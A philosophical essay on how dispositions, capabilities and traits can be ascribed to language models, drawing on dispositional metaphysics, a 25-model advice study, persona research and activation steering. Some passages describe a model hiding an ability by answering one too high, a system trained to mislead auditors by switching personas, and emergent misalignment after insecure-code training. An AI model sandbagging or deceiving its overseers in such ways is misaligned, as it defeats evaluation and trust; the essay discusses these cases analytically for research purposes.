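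Language models suit this proposal unusually well. Each exact input has a definite chance of M, so we can replace "would M" with a number:

degree of the disposition = the sum, over all C-cases x, of (share given to x) × (chance of M on x)

This is like the earlier sum for a model's conduct in a situation, except that each share is how much its case counts. The shares add up to 1, but they need not equal the chances of meeting each case in real use. Suppose two models are honest at the following rates on two kinds of question.

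| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| A user asks what the model thinks of a weak essay | 98% | 90% |
| A user asks about a mistake the model has made | 60% | 85% |
| Overall, with 90% essays and 10% mistakes | 94.2% | 89.5% |
| Overall, with 50% essays and 50% mistakes | 79.0% | 87.5% |

Model A is more honest if nine in ten cases are about essays, and Model B is more honest if the two kinds count equally. If mistakes make up a share s of the cases, Model A scores 0.98 − 0.38s and Model B scores 0.90 − 0.05s, so Model B scores higher once s exceeds about 24%. A company that offers writing advice to students might reasonably choose a share below this, and one that lets the model write software unsupervised might choose a higher one, even if they agreed on every number in the first two rows. The choice also affects whether a model counts as honest. If the suitable proportion is 85%, Model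 B is honest on both weightings, but Model A is honest only on the one that favours essays.

Some comparisons hold whatever shares we choose. If Model B were more honest than Model A on every exact input, we could call it more honest without deciding how common or important each case is.

Critics of Manley and Wasserman object that we have no principled way to weight different cases, or to compare the sizes of infinite sets of cases, such as all the ways to strike a glass. A language model has a fixed vocabulary and a maximum input length, so its possible inputs are finite, but weighting them equally would be a poor measure of anything we care about. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, inputs of the maximum length outnumber all shorter ones by about 100,000 to one, and nearly all of them are gibberish. Even the inputs that contain a question about a mistake would almost all surround it with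 noise.

A single proportion also doesn't distinguish a disposition's strength from its robustness, as Kasirzadeh and McGeer do in *Intelligent capacities in artificial systems*. Strength is how likely the disposition is to manifest under the relevant conditions, and robustness is how wide a range of conditions will bring it out. A dog that always sits for its master and ignores everyone else has a strong but not robust disposition to sit on command. Model A's honesty is a little like this, because it is very strong when the topic is someone else's work and much weaker when the topic is its own.

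Kasirzadeh and McGeer accept that ascribing dispositions depends on our purposes. For someone taking precautions, even a small chance of a bite may be enough to call a dog aggressive. They deny that this makes such descriptions arbitrary, because the descriptions help us deal with things and point to real structures that explain the behaviour. This seems right about dogs and models. But although models A and B each have a structure that explains their answers, we still have to choose how much a question about an essay should count, because the structures don't determine it.

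Barbara Vetter leaves the stimulus out of her account of dispositions. On her view, a glass is fragile because it can break, and would break in a large enough proportion of the relevant cases, whatever the cause. This may suit a word like "deceptive", since nobody can list everything that might prompt a deception. But someone still has to decide which cases are relevant and what proportion is large enough.

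### Capabilities and trying

Being able to do something is different from being disposed to do it. Vetter and Jaster (2017) illustrate the difference in *Dispositional accounts of abilities*. Someone may be able to dance a samba while reciting the alphabet without being at all disposed to, and many of us are disposed to miss our first deadlines, though missing them is not an ability. The difference matters for AI because a developer may want to know whether a model can design a pathogen even if it shows no tendency to do so.

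According to a theory that goes back to G. E. Moore in 1912, you are able to do something if you would do it if you tried. Harding and Sharadin adapt this to machine learning in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* Roughly, a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed if it "tried", where trying means that its output is best explained by its being directed at the task. There must be at least one set of background conditions, such as a prompt wording and a sampling method, under which the model would succeed across a range of questions when it tries. Failure with a clumsy prompt therefore does not show that a model lacks the capability.

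"Trying" therefore doesn't require any inner effort. Harding and Sharadin suggest testing for it by changing the input. If the model is trying to do a task, its output should change when we change something that matters to the task, and stay the same when we change something that doesn't. Suppose a model answers "57" when asked for 23 + 34. If it is trying to add, replacing 23 with 24 should change its answer, and replacing "+" with "plus" should not. But if the prompt had told the model to output 57 whatever the question, it would still answer "57" after we replaced 23 with 24, so its correct answer would not have been an attempt at addition. An evaluator should discard such answers and calculate the success rate from the rest.

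This guards against crediting a model with a capability when it succeeds only by coincidence. Models often memorise test questions during training or find shortcuts. Harding and Sharadin cite work by McCoy and colleagues on BERT, an early language model that scored well on a test of whether one sentence follows from others. Much of its success came from rules of thumb, such as accepting a conclusion if it shared enough words with the premises, and it did worse on examples chosen so that those rules gave the wrong answer.

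The test can also lead an evaluator to miss an ability that a model has. Imagine a model that always gives a total that is one too high, so that it says "58" for 23 + 34 and "59" for 24 + 34. Its answers change when the numbers change and stay the same when only the wording does, so it meets the test's criteria for trying to add. Since its answers are always wrong, an evaluator would conclude that it can't add. A better explanation is that it adds correctly and then adds one, as a model hiding its ability might. Harding and Sharadin do not claim that their test is the only way to detect trying. They acknowledge that it cannot separate two capabilities that yield the same outputs under all conditions, and that for some tasks, such as translation, any change to the input may matter. They suggest that in such cases researchers may have to look inside the model.

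A deeper objection concerns models that never try. Philosophers raised it against Moore's theory using the example of a person so afraid of spiders that he cannot bring himself to try to touch one. He would succeed if he tried, because he would try only if he had lost his phobia, but he is not able to touch a spider. Harding and Sharadin face the same difficulty with training that uses human preferences to discourage harmful output. They argue that this training usually leaves a model's capabilities intact and makes the model less likely to try to use them. If the training worked perfectly, so that no prompt could get the model to try to write hate speech, they think we would want to say that it had removed the ability. Yet it might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried.

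The suggested remedy, taken from work on human agency, is to require that some action is practically available to the model and that trying it would lead to success. How available an action is depends on how likely the model is to produce text that counts as doing it. But then a capability depends partly on how likely the model is to act in certain ways, which makes it look more like a disposition than it did at first.

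Kadri Vihvelin's reply to a similar example seems more useful here. Betty is in a coma and cannot raise her arm. Vetter and Jaster report Vihvelin's view that the coma might have disabled the mechanism that moves Betty's arm when she tries, or left it intact but prevented her from trying. If the mechanism is intact, Vihvelin thinks we can truly say in some contexts that Betty is able to raise her arm, and in others that she isn't. Vetter and Jaster are not satisfied, because in one important sense having an ability requires being able to initiate the action.

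Both senses are useful for language models. A person who can only send prompts to the perfectly trained model cannot get hate speech from it, but whether the mechanism is intact matters a great deal to someone who has the weights and can train the model further. Harding and Sharadin count the retrained model as a different model, but they take the ease of retraining as evidence about the original. They suggest that the amount of computation retraining requires could measure how hard the capability is to bring out.

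Kasirzadeh and McGeer think abilities differ from dispositions like fragility in a way these theories miss. People acquire abilities by practising and responding to feedback, and lose them if they stop, whereas a glass does nothing to become fragile. They think old rule-based programs, such as the 1966 chatbot ELIZA, are like the glass, because a programmer wrote the rules and experience never changes them. Systems that learn from rewards and penalties, such as the Go-playing program AlphaGo, have something closer to human abilities. But they say these systems keep their abilities without practice and that engineers can copy them whole. They also accept that a physical duplicate of a skilled person would have the same skills without having practised. So the distinction explains how abilities arise and last, but doesn't show that having one requires anything beyond present structure.

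They also follow Ryle in distinguishing habits, which are routine, from skills, which a person keeps adjusting to new circumstances. They suggest that even a skilled mountaineer's brain is not ready in advance for everything the mountaineer might meet, so the robustness of a skill is spread out over time as the brain changes. A language model whose weights no longer change has to adapt through the text that builds up in its input. Because its weights are fixed, its response to each input is a fact about its present structure, even if no one has ever tried that input.

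### Google's study of 25 models

In practice, researchers usually measure dispositions by choosing a set of cases and scoring the replies. Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at Google, did this on a large scale in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*. They began with questionnaires that psychologists use to measure empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness. They discarded statements that could not be turned into advice, such as "I sweat when anxious", which left 161. They rewrote each of these as a recommendation, then had Google's Gemini 3 model write 16 short dilemmas for it. In one, a user's sister has lost her job and owes the user $500, and the user asks whether to demand the money now or give her more time.

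Of the 2,576 dilemmas, 2,357 passed a check by three reviewers. For each of these, ten people from a pool of 550 then said which of two actions was preferable. The researchers put every dilemma to 25 models, sampling 20 replies from each model at temperature 1.0, and another model, Gemini 3 Flash, judged which action each reply recommended. The researchers checked 100 of its judgements and found no errors.

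The models were much more uniform than the people. Even where people split almost evenly, a model usually recommended the same action in over 90% of its replies. Where at least eight of the ten people agreed, small models often did little better than chance at siding with the majority. In a blog post with the same title, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and Nezry (2026) describe the large models as close to perfect when all ten people agreed. But when agreement was below 90%, even leading models took the minority side in 15–20% of cases. One user had five minutes to buy a cheap trip to Iceland and had not checked their savings or work schedule. All ten people said to wait, but xAI's Grok 4 said to book.

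How far these results describe the models' dispositions depends on several of the researchers' choices. The most important is probably the instruction they added to every dilemma, which told the model to reply in at most two sentences and recommend exactly one action. Taubenfeld and colleagues say they needed it because most models otherwise frequently replied that either action was possible. So the same models may be disposed to hedge when a user simply asks for advice, and to pick a side when the user forbids hedging. The human participants, by contrast, could answer that the two actions were about the same, and did so 7% of the time. The researchers counted each such answer as half a vote for each action.

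The paper describes the models' uniformity as overconfidence, but it compares 20 replies from one model with single replies from ten different people. One person who faced the same dilemma 20 times, with no memory of earlier occasions, might also give the same answer nearly every time. A model that found one action only slightly better could recommend it in every reply without being confident. The result does show that a model is a poor stand-in for a varied population, which matters for simulating surveys. The percentages also depend on the sampling temperature, since lowering it would generally make the replies more uniform.

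The level of agreement is uncertain too, because ten people are a small sample. If 60% of the wider population would prefer an action, the chance that at least eight of ten randomly chosen people prefer it is about 17%. Some of the dilemmas on which models went against a "consensus" may therefore divide the public. Most of the people were from the United States and the United Kingdom, so the sample also represents a fairly narrow public.

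The researchers also chose the mix of cases. They told Gemini to make some dilemmas one-sided and others ambiguous, and wrote the same number of dilemmas for each questionnaire statement, so the overall rates do not measure how often a model would give unpopular advice to real users. A different mix could easily reorder two leading models with similar scores, but it would be less likely to reverse the large gap between small and large models, which appeared both when people were unanimous and when only eight in ten agreed.

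What "impulsive" means depends on how researchers set up the test. Taubenfeld and colleagues measured what models recommend to other people, so here it means disposed to recommend impulsive actions. When asked how far they agreed with the original recommendations, every model rated itself below 4 out of 7 for impulsiveness, yet most recommended the impulsive action more than half the time. The researchers take this as evidence that such self-reports predict behaviour badly. However, the dilemmas they used for this comparison were ones that divided people, and acting quickly was often sensible. A model could consistently agree that people should generally think before they act and still advise many of these users not to wait. The stronger evidence is that the models' self-ratings often failed to predict which of them would give more impulsive advice than the others.

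## The bearer of a disposition and its causal basis

Every analysis of "x is disposed to M in C" leaves open what x is. For a chatbot, x could be the weights, the weights together with a system prompt, the whole product with its tools and filters, a single running conversation, or the character the model plays. "Claude refuses to do that" could be about any of these, and may be true of some and false of others.

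### Where the bearer stops and the stimulus starts

Suppose two banks run copies of the same model. The first bank's system prompt forbids mentioning competitors, and the second bank's prompt doesn't refer to them. If a customer asks which bank has the cheapest mortgage, the first chatbot declines to answer and the second answers. The weights are identical, so the difference must come from outside them. Philosophers use the same test to define intrinsic properties. A property of a thing is extrinsic if a perfect duplicate of that thing could lack it.

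The weights alone still have a disposition to decline. They determine a function f(s, m), which gives the reply probabilities for a system prompt s and a message m. Both copies of the weights are disposed to decline when the input is the first bank's prompt followed by the customer's question. The weights and the first bank's prompt, taken together, are disposed to decline when the input is the question alone. The same value of f makes both claims true, and they differ only in whether s is counted as part of the stimulus or part of the bearer.

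In *Finkish Dispositions*, Lewis makes a similar point about himself and a yellow disc. We could say that the disc is disposed to give him a sensation of yellow, that he is disposed to respond to the disc, or that the pair is disposed to respond when its two parts come together. He thinks the choice makes no difference in ordinary cases. It can matter when bringing the parts together would change one of them, as with a monitor that clears a model's weights when a fraudulent request arrives. A system prompt doesn't change the weights, so a model with a system prompt is an ordinary case.

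The choice still has practical consequences. If a hospital deploys the first bank's model, the model keeps the dispositions of its weights but loses what the bank's prompt contributed.

### Can a disposition be extrinsic?

McKitrick (1999), in *The Metaphysics of Dispositions*, argues that choosing a large enough bearer does not make every disposition intrinsic. A vulnerable object, for example, stops being vulnerable if someone builds a fortress around it, although nothing inside the object has changed.

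She developed the view in a 2003 paper. According to Park's *Against Extrinsic Dispositions* (2017), she holds that an object has a disposition if there is a manifestation, there are circumstances in which it would occur, a matching counterfactual is true of the object, and we have an overtly dispositional expression for it. Vulnerability seems to qualify. Its manifestation is harm, the circumstances are an attack, an unprotected object would be harmed if attacked, and "vulnerable" is overtly dispositional. A duplicate of that object inside a fortress would not be harmed, so duplicates can differ in vulnerability.

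Being easy to misuse looks like a disposition of this kind. Suppose a model would give a nerve-agent recipe to anyone who asked, and that one copy of its weights is on a public website and an identical copy is on a locked server. Someone who wanted the recipe could get it from the first copy but not the second.

Johnston, Molnar and Lewis deny that there are extrinsic dispositions, and Park agrees. *Against Extrinsic Dispositions* proposes that an object has a disposition if and only if, under a certain condition, it would interact with another object in a certain manner. Park thinks this definition is simpler and fits better with the usual definitions of intrinsic and extrinsic properties. It also fits the intuition that an object would keep its dispositions in a world that contained nothing else. A defender of this view can say that the fortress only keeps attackers away from an object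 they would still damage if they reached it. Likewise, the locked copy would still supply the recipe if a request got through.

McKitrick's opponents can always restate the stimulus like this, but then "vulnerable" and "easy to misuse" lose their ordinary meanings. A security officer who calls a server vulnerable is talking about its surroundings too. Park's usage has a different advantage because it separates problems we can solve with a lock from problems that require changing the weights. The two sides can agree about what each copy would output and who could reach it, so an evaluator can report both facts.

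### Conversations and characters

Most users don't think they are talking to a file of weights or a company's product. Schmidt's *You've never talked to a language model* (2023) argues that it is a category error to think they are talking to any entity at all. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that they are talking to a virtual entity bound to a conversation's thread of memory, rather than to the abstract model or the hardware. He compares this with the television series *Severance*, in which one person has separate memories at work and at home. The hardware is a poor candidate partly because current models run on infrastructure spread across many machines, as the podcast episode *When we talk to AI, what are we talking to?* explains.

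A conversation thread, together with the model's weights, is a reasonable bearer for some dispositions. If a user mentions a nut allergy, the model may avoid nuts in every recipe it suggests for the rest of that conversation, while thousands of other conversations with the same weights are unaffected. The disposition survives if a different machine running the same weights handles the next message. But if the company replaces the model halfway through the conversation, later recipes may contain almonds even though the text of the conversation so far is unchanged, so the bearer has to include the weights.

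Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, criticizes Chalmers for concentrating on the mechanics and offering no account of phenomenology (what experience is like). That omission may matter for whether there is anyone to talk to, but it matters less for dispositions, since a glass can be fragile without experiencing anything.

Another candidate for the bearer is the character the system plays. In *The Persona Selection Model*, published by Anthropic, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) start from the first stage of training, in which a model learns to imitate many characters by learning to predict all kinds of text. On their account, later training mostly refines one of these characters, "the Assistant", whose traits then largely determine how the system behaves. They distinguish this character from the "AI assistant", which is the whole system.

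Some dispositions seem to belong to a character. Berglund and colleagues trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German, with no examples of it doing so. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model replied in German. The view that characters bear dispositions also explains why the effects of training can spread. A model trained to write insecure code for users who didn't ask for it may go on to express a wish to harm people, but this doesn't happen when the training requests ask for insecure code. The code is the same in both cases, but it suggests a malicious author only when users didn't ask for it to be insecure.

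However, the character and the system can have different dispositions. A Claude model running a vending-machine business told a customer that it was wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie and would deliver the products in person. The character might make that delivery, but the system could not.

The reverse case, in which a system is disposed to mislead users although none of its characters is, is more worrying. Marks and colleagues imagine training a model to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. The model might learn to play someone who knows and pretends not to. Or it might usually play Alice, whose knowledge runs to 2025, but switch to Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020, whenever the Olympics come up. Bob would be honest in saying he doesn't know, so an auditor who looked only for a dishonest character would miss the system's disposition to mislead.

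Opinions differ on how much of a system's behaviour comes from outside its characters. Marks and colleagues describe an "operating system" view, in which the model only simulates characters and has no aims of its own, and a "shoggoth" view, named after a fictional monster, in which the model has its own aims and uses the character as a mask. They also describe an intermediate view, in which a simple mechanism chooses between characters, for instance by switching to whichever one keeps the user engaged. They don't know which is right, and their own observations support different views.

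Given the words "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual conversation format, Claude Opus 4.6 produced the technical data of a programming notebook, as if the request were a line in a file. Its disposition to help disappeared along with the format. But in another test, a user promised to set a probability problem if a coin landed heads and to ask for a program for poisoning a city's water if it landed tails, and the message broke off just before the result. Claude Sonnet 4.5, continuing the user's message, wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Over 50 versions, half of which swapped the two sides of the coin, it systematically favoured the result that led to the task it preferred. Before its later training, the same model usually stayed near 50%.

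The Assistant wasn't speaking in that test, so the preference wasn't confined to the Assistant's lines. The model itself may have acquired the preference, or the character's traits may carry over into everything the model writes. It may also be wrong to look for just one character, since Shanahan describes models as playing a distribution of characters at once. A character is probably best treated as a summary of what the weights are disposed to produce in certain contexts. The summary can be very useful for predicting the model's output, but the weights and the preceding text cause that output.

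### Self-description and conduct

If a character's traits largely determine a system's behaviour, asking the system about those traits might reveal them. Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, tested this with questionnaires on self-regulation and the "Big Five" personality traits, which include agreeableness and neuroticism. They first compared six models with versions of the same models trained to follow instructions. The trained versions' answers scored higher on openness and agreeableness and lower on neuroticism, and on five of the six traits they varied less when the researchers repeated the questions.

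The researchers then gave behavioural tasks to 12 instruction-trained models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. To measure risk-taking, they asked how many of 32 cards a model would turn over when good cards earned points and bad ones lost them. A word-association task measured social bias. Two other measures compared a model's stated confidence with its accuracy and with its confidence on a second look. To test for sycophancy, they had each model answer a moral dilemma, then showed it the dilemma again with a user's contrary opinion. Only about 24% of the associations between a self-reported trait and a task were statistically significant. Of these, 52% went in the direction that studies of people would predict, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

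This evidence is weaker than it looks. Han and colleagues fitted a separate statistical model for each language model, so they compared repeated runs of the same weights under three system prompts and three temperatures, whereas personality research compares different people. If a trait belongs to the weights, every run shares it. The runs then differ largely because of wording and sampling, and we have little reason to expect a questionnaire to track those effects. Taubenfeld and colleagues, however, compared different models and also found that self-ratings often failed to predict which models gave more impulsive advice.

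A second experiment avoids the problem by changing the character deliberately. When the system prompt described an agreeable person, models rated themselves much more agreeable (a regression coefficient of 3.95), but the prompt had no detectable effect on sycophancy (0.03, p = 0.67). An agreeable person needn't give up a moral opinion under pressure, so the models might still have become more agreeable in other ways. But the result shows that a prompt can greatly change how a character describes itself without detectably changing a behaviour that goes with that description in people.

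### Three theses about causal bases

Whatever has the disposition, something about it should explain the manifestation. Prior, Pargetter and Jackson (1982), in *Three theses about dispositions*, hold that every disposition has a causal basis, that the disposition is distinct from its basis, and that the disposition itself causes nothing. For the first thesis they consider an object A that someone knocks in a deterministic world. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports it, the argument runs roughly as follows:

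1. Either prior conditions determine that A breaks, or they determine that it doesn't.
2. If they determine that it doesn't break, A is not fragile.
3. If they determine that it breaks, some earlier condition was sufficient for the breaking and helped to produce it.
4. So if A is fragile, it has a causal basis.

The second premise is false of a fragile glass in packing, unless we count only knocks the glass receives when unpacked. The conclusion also doesn't follow as stated, because the sufficient condition might lie partly outside A. For example, when the first bank's chatbot declines to discuss competitors, the condition includes the bank's prompt. This problem is easy to fix when the stimulus is an exact input to a language model, because the whole prompt is then part of the stimulus and only the weights are left to be the basis.

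This argument leaves open whether a disposition could be its own basis. Prior, Pargetter and Jackson's second thesis rules this out, and the case for it starts from the fact that different structures can underlie the same disposition. In McKitrick's example, a wine glass and an eggshell are both fragile, but the glass shatters because of its silicon bonds and the eggshell is built quite differently. The argument is then:

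1. If fragility were the same property as having the glass's bonds, nothing could be fragile without those bonds.
2. An eggshell is fragile without them.
3. So fragility is not the same property as having those bonds.

McKitrick also mentions that two dispositions can share one causal basis, as electrical and thermal conductivity do in metals. If each were identical to that basis, they would be identical to each other, but they are different dispositions. Prior, Pargetter and Jackson conclude that a disposition is a second-order property, that of having some property or other that plays the right causal role.

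David Armstrong rejects the first premise. He holds that "fragility" refers to whichever property in fact plays the role, though a different property could have. Prior, Pargetter and Jackson reply that the name of a property refers to the same property in every possible situation. Stephen Mumford identifies only particular instances of a disposition with instances of its causal basis, so this glass's fragility is its having these bonds, and the eggshell's fragility can be something else. Mumford's view suits an engineer who wants to remove one model's disposition to flatter, since the engineer has to change something in that model's weights. But if we say that GPT-4o and Claude are both disposed to flatter, we can't mean that they share a set of weights. They seem to share the second-order property.

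The third thesis is harder to accept. If the bonds are enough to explain why the glass broke, its fragility may seem to play no causal role. By the same reasoning, "the model lied because it is deceptive" would not name a cause. McKitrick's thesis denies that one complete explanation excludes all others, and in *Are dispositions causally relevant?*, McKitrick (2005) argues that the most plausible accounts of causal relevance count dispositions as relevant. That seems right if relevance is a matter of dependence, since a model that wasn't disposed to lie would probably not have lied. Even so, an engineer can't work out from the word "deceptive" which weights to change.

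### Activation directions

"The weights" is a correct answer to the question of what a trait's basis is, but not an informative one. Interpretability researchers have looked for something narrower. At a given layer, a model's activations form a list of numbers h, and a direction is another list v of the same length. The dot product h · v measures how strongly the activations point along v. To steer the model, researchers replace h with

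h + αv

where α is a number they choose, and let the later layers run as usual. Heidari and colleagues used this kind of intervention when they pushed activations towards the evaluation side.

Marks and colleagues summarise several such studies. In 2025 Chen and colleagues found "persona vectors" for traits such as evil, sycophancy and a tendency to make up facts. Steering with these vectors produced the matching behaviour. Training data, system prompts and examples in the conversation could raise or lower the activations along them. Wang and colleagues found a "toxic persona" feature in versions of GPT-4o that had become broadly misaligned after narrow training. Steering with it amplified or suppressed the misaligned behaviour. The feature was also active on quotations from morally dubious characters in ordinary text.

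Lu and colleagues found an "Assistant Axis" in models' activations, which was already present before post-training. Steering the activations away from the Assistant end seemed to make models stop identifying as AI assistants. Some kinds of conversation, such as emotional ones, also moved the activations away from that end, and the models then behaved less like the Assistant.

These experiments show that the directions affect behaviour, but a direction is not quite a causal basis. A model that isn't running has weights but no activations, and it keeps its dispositions, as a glass in a cupboard stays fragile. The basis of sycophancy would therefore have to include the weights that raise h · v when a user fishes for praise and the weights that turn a high h · v into flattery. Steering changes h · v directly, so it tests only the second group. If no actual request ever raised h · v in a model,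 adding αv could still make it flatter people, even though it would have no disposition to flatter anyone who asks for an opinion. The finding that prompts and training data move activations along the vectors matters because it bears on the first group.

If lowering h · v stops the behaviour, the behaviour depended on h · v for the inputs the researchers tried. Other inputs might produce the same behaviour by another route. One trait name may also cover several bases. Chen and colleagues broke their "evil" vector down into features for psychological manipulation, insults and conspiracy theories, and a model might have one of these tendencies without the others. Marks and colleagues add that current methods may favour representations left over from the first stage of training, if those are easier to interpret. Some features appear only after later training and often concern behaviour such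 as refusal, though one study put them at under 1% of the total.

### The same behaviour from different structures

If a disposition doesn't determine its basis in glasses and eggshells, we shouldn't expect it to do so in networks, and for networks we can prove it. Take a network with one hidden layer,

y = W₂ g(W₁x)

where W₁ and W₂ are tables of weights and g applies the same simple function to each hidden unit separately. If we reorder the rows of W₁ and reorder the columns of W₂ to match, the network adds up the same terms in a different order and, in exact arithmetic, gives the same output for every x. With 1,000 hidden units that all differ, there are 1,000! such orderings, a number with more than 2,500 digits.

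This is a rather trivial kind of difference, like renumbering the houses in a street. We get a more interesting one by leaving out g. The network then computes y = W₂W₁x, and for any invertible matrix A of the right size,

W₂W₁ = (W₂A⁻¹)(AW₁)

The hidden activations change from W₁x to AW₁x, so each new unit can be a mixture of the old ones. The outputs are exactly the same, but an individual unit may respond to something completely different.

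Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, analysed two-layer linear networks of this kind and simulated nonlinear ones. They found that two networks can compute the same function with dissimilar representations, or different functions with similar representations. Requiring a network to tolerate noise in its weights narrowed down its representations, but requiring it to tolerate noise in its inputs or to generalise well didn't.

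Tolerance to noise can narrow the choice among networks that compute the same function. Suppose a network multiplies its input by a and then by b, and the overall factor must be 6, as with the pairs (1, 6) and (2, 3). If a and b have small independent errors of equal variance, the variance of the output error is roughly proportional to a² + b², which is 37 for the first pair and 13 for the second. Of the infinitely many pairs whose product is 6, only two reach the minimum of 12, with a and b both equal to √6 or both equal to −√6. If training favours such tolerance, real networks may resemble one another more than their behaviour requires. Braun and colleagues suggest that similar representations reflect computational advantages of this sort rather than just a shared function.

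Ned Block described a more extreme difference in 1981. He imagined a machine that holds a conversation by looking up each reply in a table, which its programmers have filled with a sensible answer to every possible conversation up to some length. A table for a language model would store the model's next-token probabilities for every possible text. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the texts of exactly 100 tokens alone would need 10⁵⁰⁰ entries, while the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Nobody could build such a table, but Block's argument depends only on its being possible in principle. He concluded that the machine would not be intelligent, however well it talked, and that intelligence must therefore depend partly on how a system produces its answers.

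One can reject that conclusion and still accept that the table and the network have very different causal bases. The table would match the network on every exact input, so the two would share any disposition that we define by scoring outputs on texts. But they wouldn't share all their dispositions. Altering one entry in the table would change its output on a single text, whereas altering one weight in the network could change its output on a vast number of texts. Two systems that give the same output for every input can therefore respond differently to changes in their parts, and anyone who has a real network's weights can make such changes and observe the effects.

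## Essential properties and powers

Block's table and the network it imitates have different causal bases, but we described both by what they do. A table entry supplies a probability when its text arrives, and a weight passes on a signal when one reaches it. If the basis of one disposition is a collection of smaller dispositions, the smaller ones presumably have bases too. Philosophers disagree about whether this series must end in properties that are more than dispositions.

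### Charge and the laws of nature

Two electrons repel each other because both have negative charge. Categoricalists hold that charge is a categorical property, meaning that nothing in its nature concerns repelling. On their view, electrons repel each other because the laws of nature connect charge with repulsion, and under different laws the same property could make them attract. David Armstrong took laws to be relations of necessitation between properties, while Lewis took them to be the best summary of the regularities in what happens. Armstrong contrasts categoricalism with a conception of properties as "powers to act and be acted upon".

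Dispositional essentialists accept that rival conception, at least for the basic properties of physics. Sydney Shoemaker argued in 1980 that a property's identity depends on what it contributes to the powers of the things that have it. Ellis and Lierse (1994), in *Dispositional Essentialism*, extended the idea to natural kinds of processes, which they take to be essentially displays of dispositions. Alexander Bird used it to explain laws. Friend and Kimpton-Nye (2023), in *Dispositions and Powers*, set out his argument, which runs roughly as follows:

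1. By its nature, property P disposes whatever has it to do M in circumstances S.
2. So in every possible world, anything with P would do M if it were in S.
3. So in every possible world, everything that has P and is in S does M.

The conclusion is necessary and has the form of a law. The second step relies on the simple conditional analysis. Finks and masks are counterexamples to that analysis for glasses and chatbots, but Bird argues that it holds for fundamental dispositions.

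The usual complaint against categoricalism is that it gives charge a hidden nature. *Causal Structuralism, Dispositional Actualism, and Counterfactual Conditionals* (Eagle 2009) quotes John Hawthorne's version, on which everything science knows about negative charge concerns its causal role. If charge also had a nature separate from that role, two properties could exchange roles and no experiment would reveal it. Lewis accepted that we are ignorant of such natures. Bird thinks the problem is worse, because two properties might share the role of mass at the same time. The phrase "the property that plays the mass role" would then fail to pick out one property, and we could never find out. Jonathan Schaffer replies that we can know these natures. Such undetectable possibilities are a reason to avoid positing natures that play no part in physics, though they don't show that categoricalism is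 false. The complaint has much less force against shape, since we know from geometry what a sphere is.

Opponents argue that a world of powers alone leads to a regress. If every property is a power, a thing that manifests one power only acquires others, which are again only readiness for something further. Armstrong compared such things to travellers who are always repacking their bags and never leave. E. J. Lowe raised a related problem about identity. If P's identity depends on Q's, and Q's on R's, the chain either goes on forever or returns to P, and apparently none of these properties ever has its identity fixed.

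Bird replied that a pattern of relations can distinguish its members. A neural network roughly illustrates how. Suppose we erase the labels on the hidden units and keep only the weighted connections. If two units have exactly the same incoming and outgoing weights, swapping them leaves the diagram unchanged, so the pattern doesn't distinguish them. If every rearrangement would change the diagram, each unit has a unique position in it. Critics object that this shows only that the members are distinct, not what any of them is. The objection is less troubling for a network, because the pattern begins and ends in tokens, which we can identify without mentioning weights. Yates (2018) proposes something similar for physics. On his view the basic properties are pure powers, but the structure that gives them their identities also contains qualities, such as shapes, that physical things realise.

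### From behaviour down to physics

If a model's weights are the basis of its refusals, we can ask what a weight is. A simple unit with two inputs computes

output = g(w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + b)

where a₁ and a₂ are the activations it receives and b is a constant. If w₁ is 0.5, then raising a₁ by 2 raises the sum inside the brackets by 1. That conditional is all we mean by saying that the connection has a weight of 0.5. The number 0.5 alone isn't a disposition, but it isn't a weight either until an architecture gives it this job.

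The comparison between weights and the shape of a glass has a limit. We can write out the weights without mentioning any request or reply, but we cannot explain what makes them weights without saying how units would respond to inputs. A computational description of a model's structure therefore already describes dispositions. When the weights fix the model's output, many facts about how individual units respond together fix how the whole model responds.

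One level down, in the hardware, a memory chip typically stores each binary digit as the presence or absence of charge in a microscopic capacitor. To read the digit, the chip connects the capacitor to a wire, whose voltage then rises or falls slightly. "This cell holds a 1" is therefore also dispositional, since it describes how the voltage would change if the chip read the cell. That disposition depends on the amount of charge and the layout of silicon and metal. We can describe the layout geometrically, so an engineer looking for a categorical basis can find part of one there.

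Categoricalists and dispositional essentialists disagree about whether an exact physical duplicate of a server that runs an AI model could exist in a world where charge obeys a different law. Categoricalists think it could, and that the duplicate might not run the model at all. On their view, physical structure fixes a machine's dispositions only together with the laws of nature. Dispositional essentialists reply that nothing in that world would have charge, so no server there would be a duplicate of the original. They hold that the same physical structure brings the same basic powers, although circumstances may prevent those powers from showing.

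The disagreement affects how strong the word "fix" is when we apply it to a machine, but not what the machine would do on any input an engineer could send it, because both sides accept the same laws for the actual world. *Realization, Powers, and Property Identity* (Shoemaker 2011) mentions a weaker thesis, that within any one world properties with the same causal profile are identical, and this is strong enough for claims about real servers.

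Philosophers also disagree about whether any properties above the level of basic physics are powers. Bird allows that some evolved properties are, such as sightedness, because natural selection favoured animals for what sight disposed them to do and because many different structures can produce sight. A model's tendency to refuse might qualify on similar grounds, since training also keeps changes to the weights because of their effects on the output. Friend and Kimpton-Nye discuss a looser account, on which a power is any property that fully grounds a disposition. They argue that every property that helps explain something would then be a power.

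### Two arguments about artificial minds

Some philosophers draw conclusions about consciousness from the dispositional character of programs. In *Powerful Qualities, Phenomenal Properties, and AI*, a chapter of *Artificial Dispositions*, Coates (2023) observes that engineers turn the steps of an algorithm into physical dispositions to pass from one state to another. If these dispositions alone determine what an artificial agent does, any mental property that helps explain its behaviour must apparently be dispositional too. This conflicts with what Coates calls the Intuitive View, which holds that the nature of pain is how it feels and that people are disposed to take painkillers partly because they are in pain.

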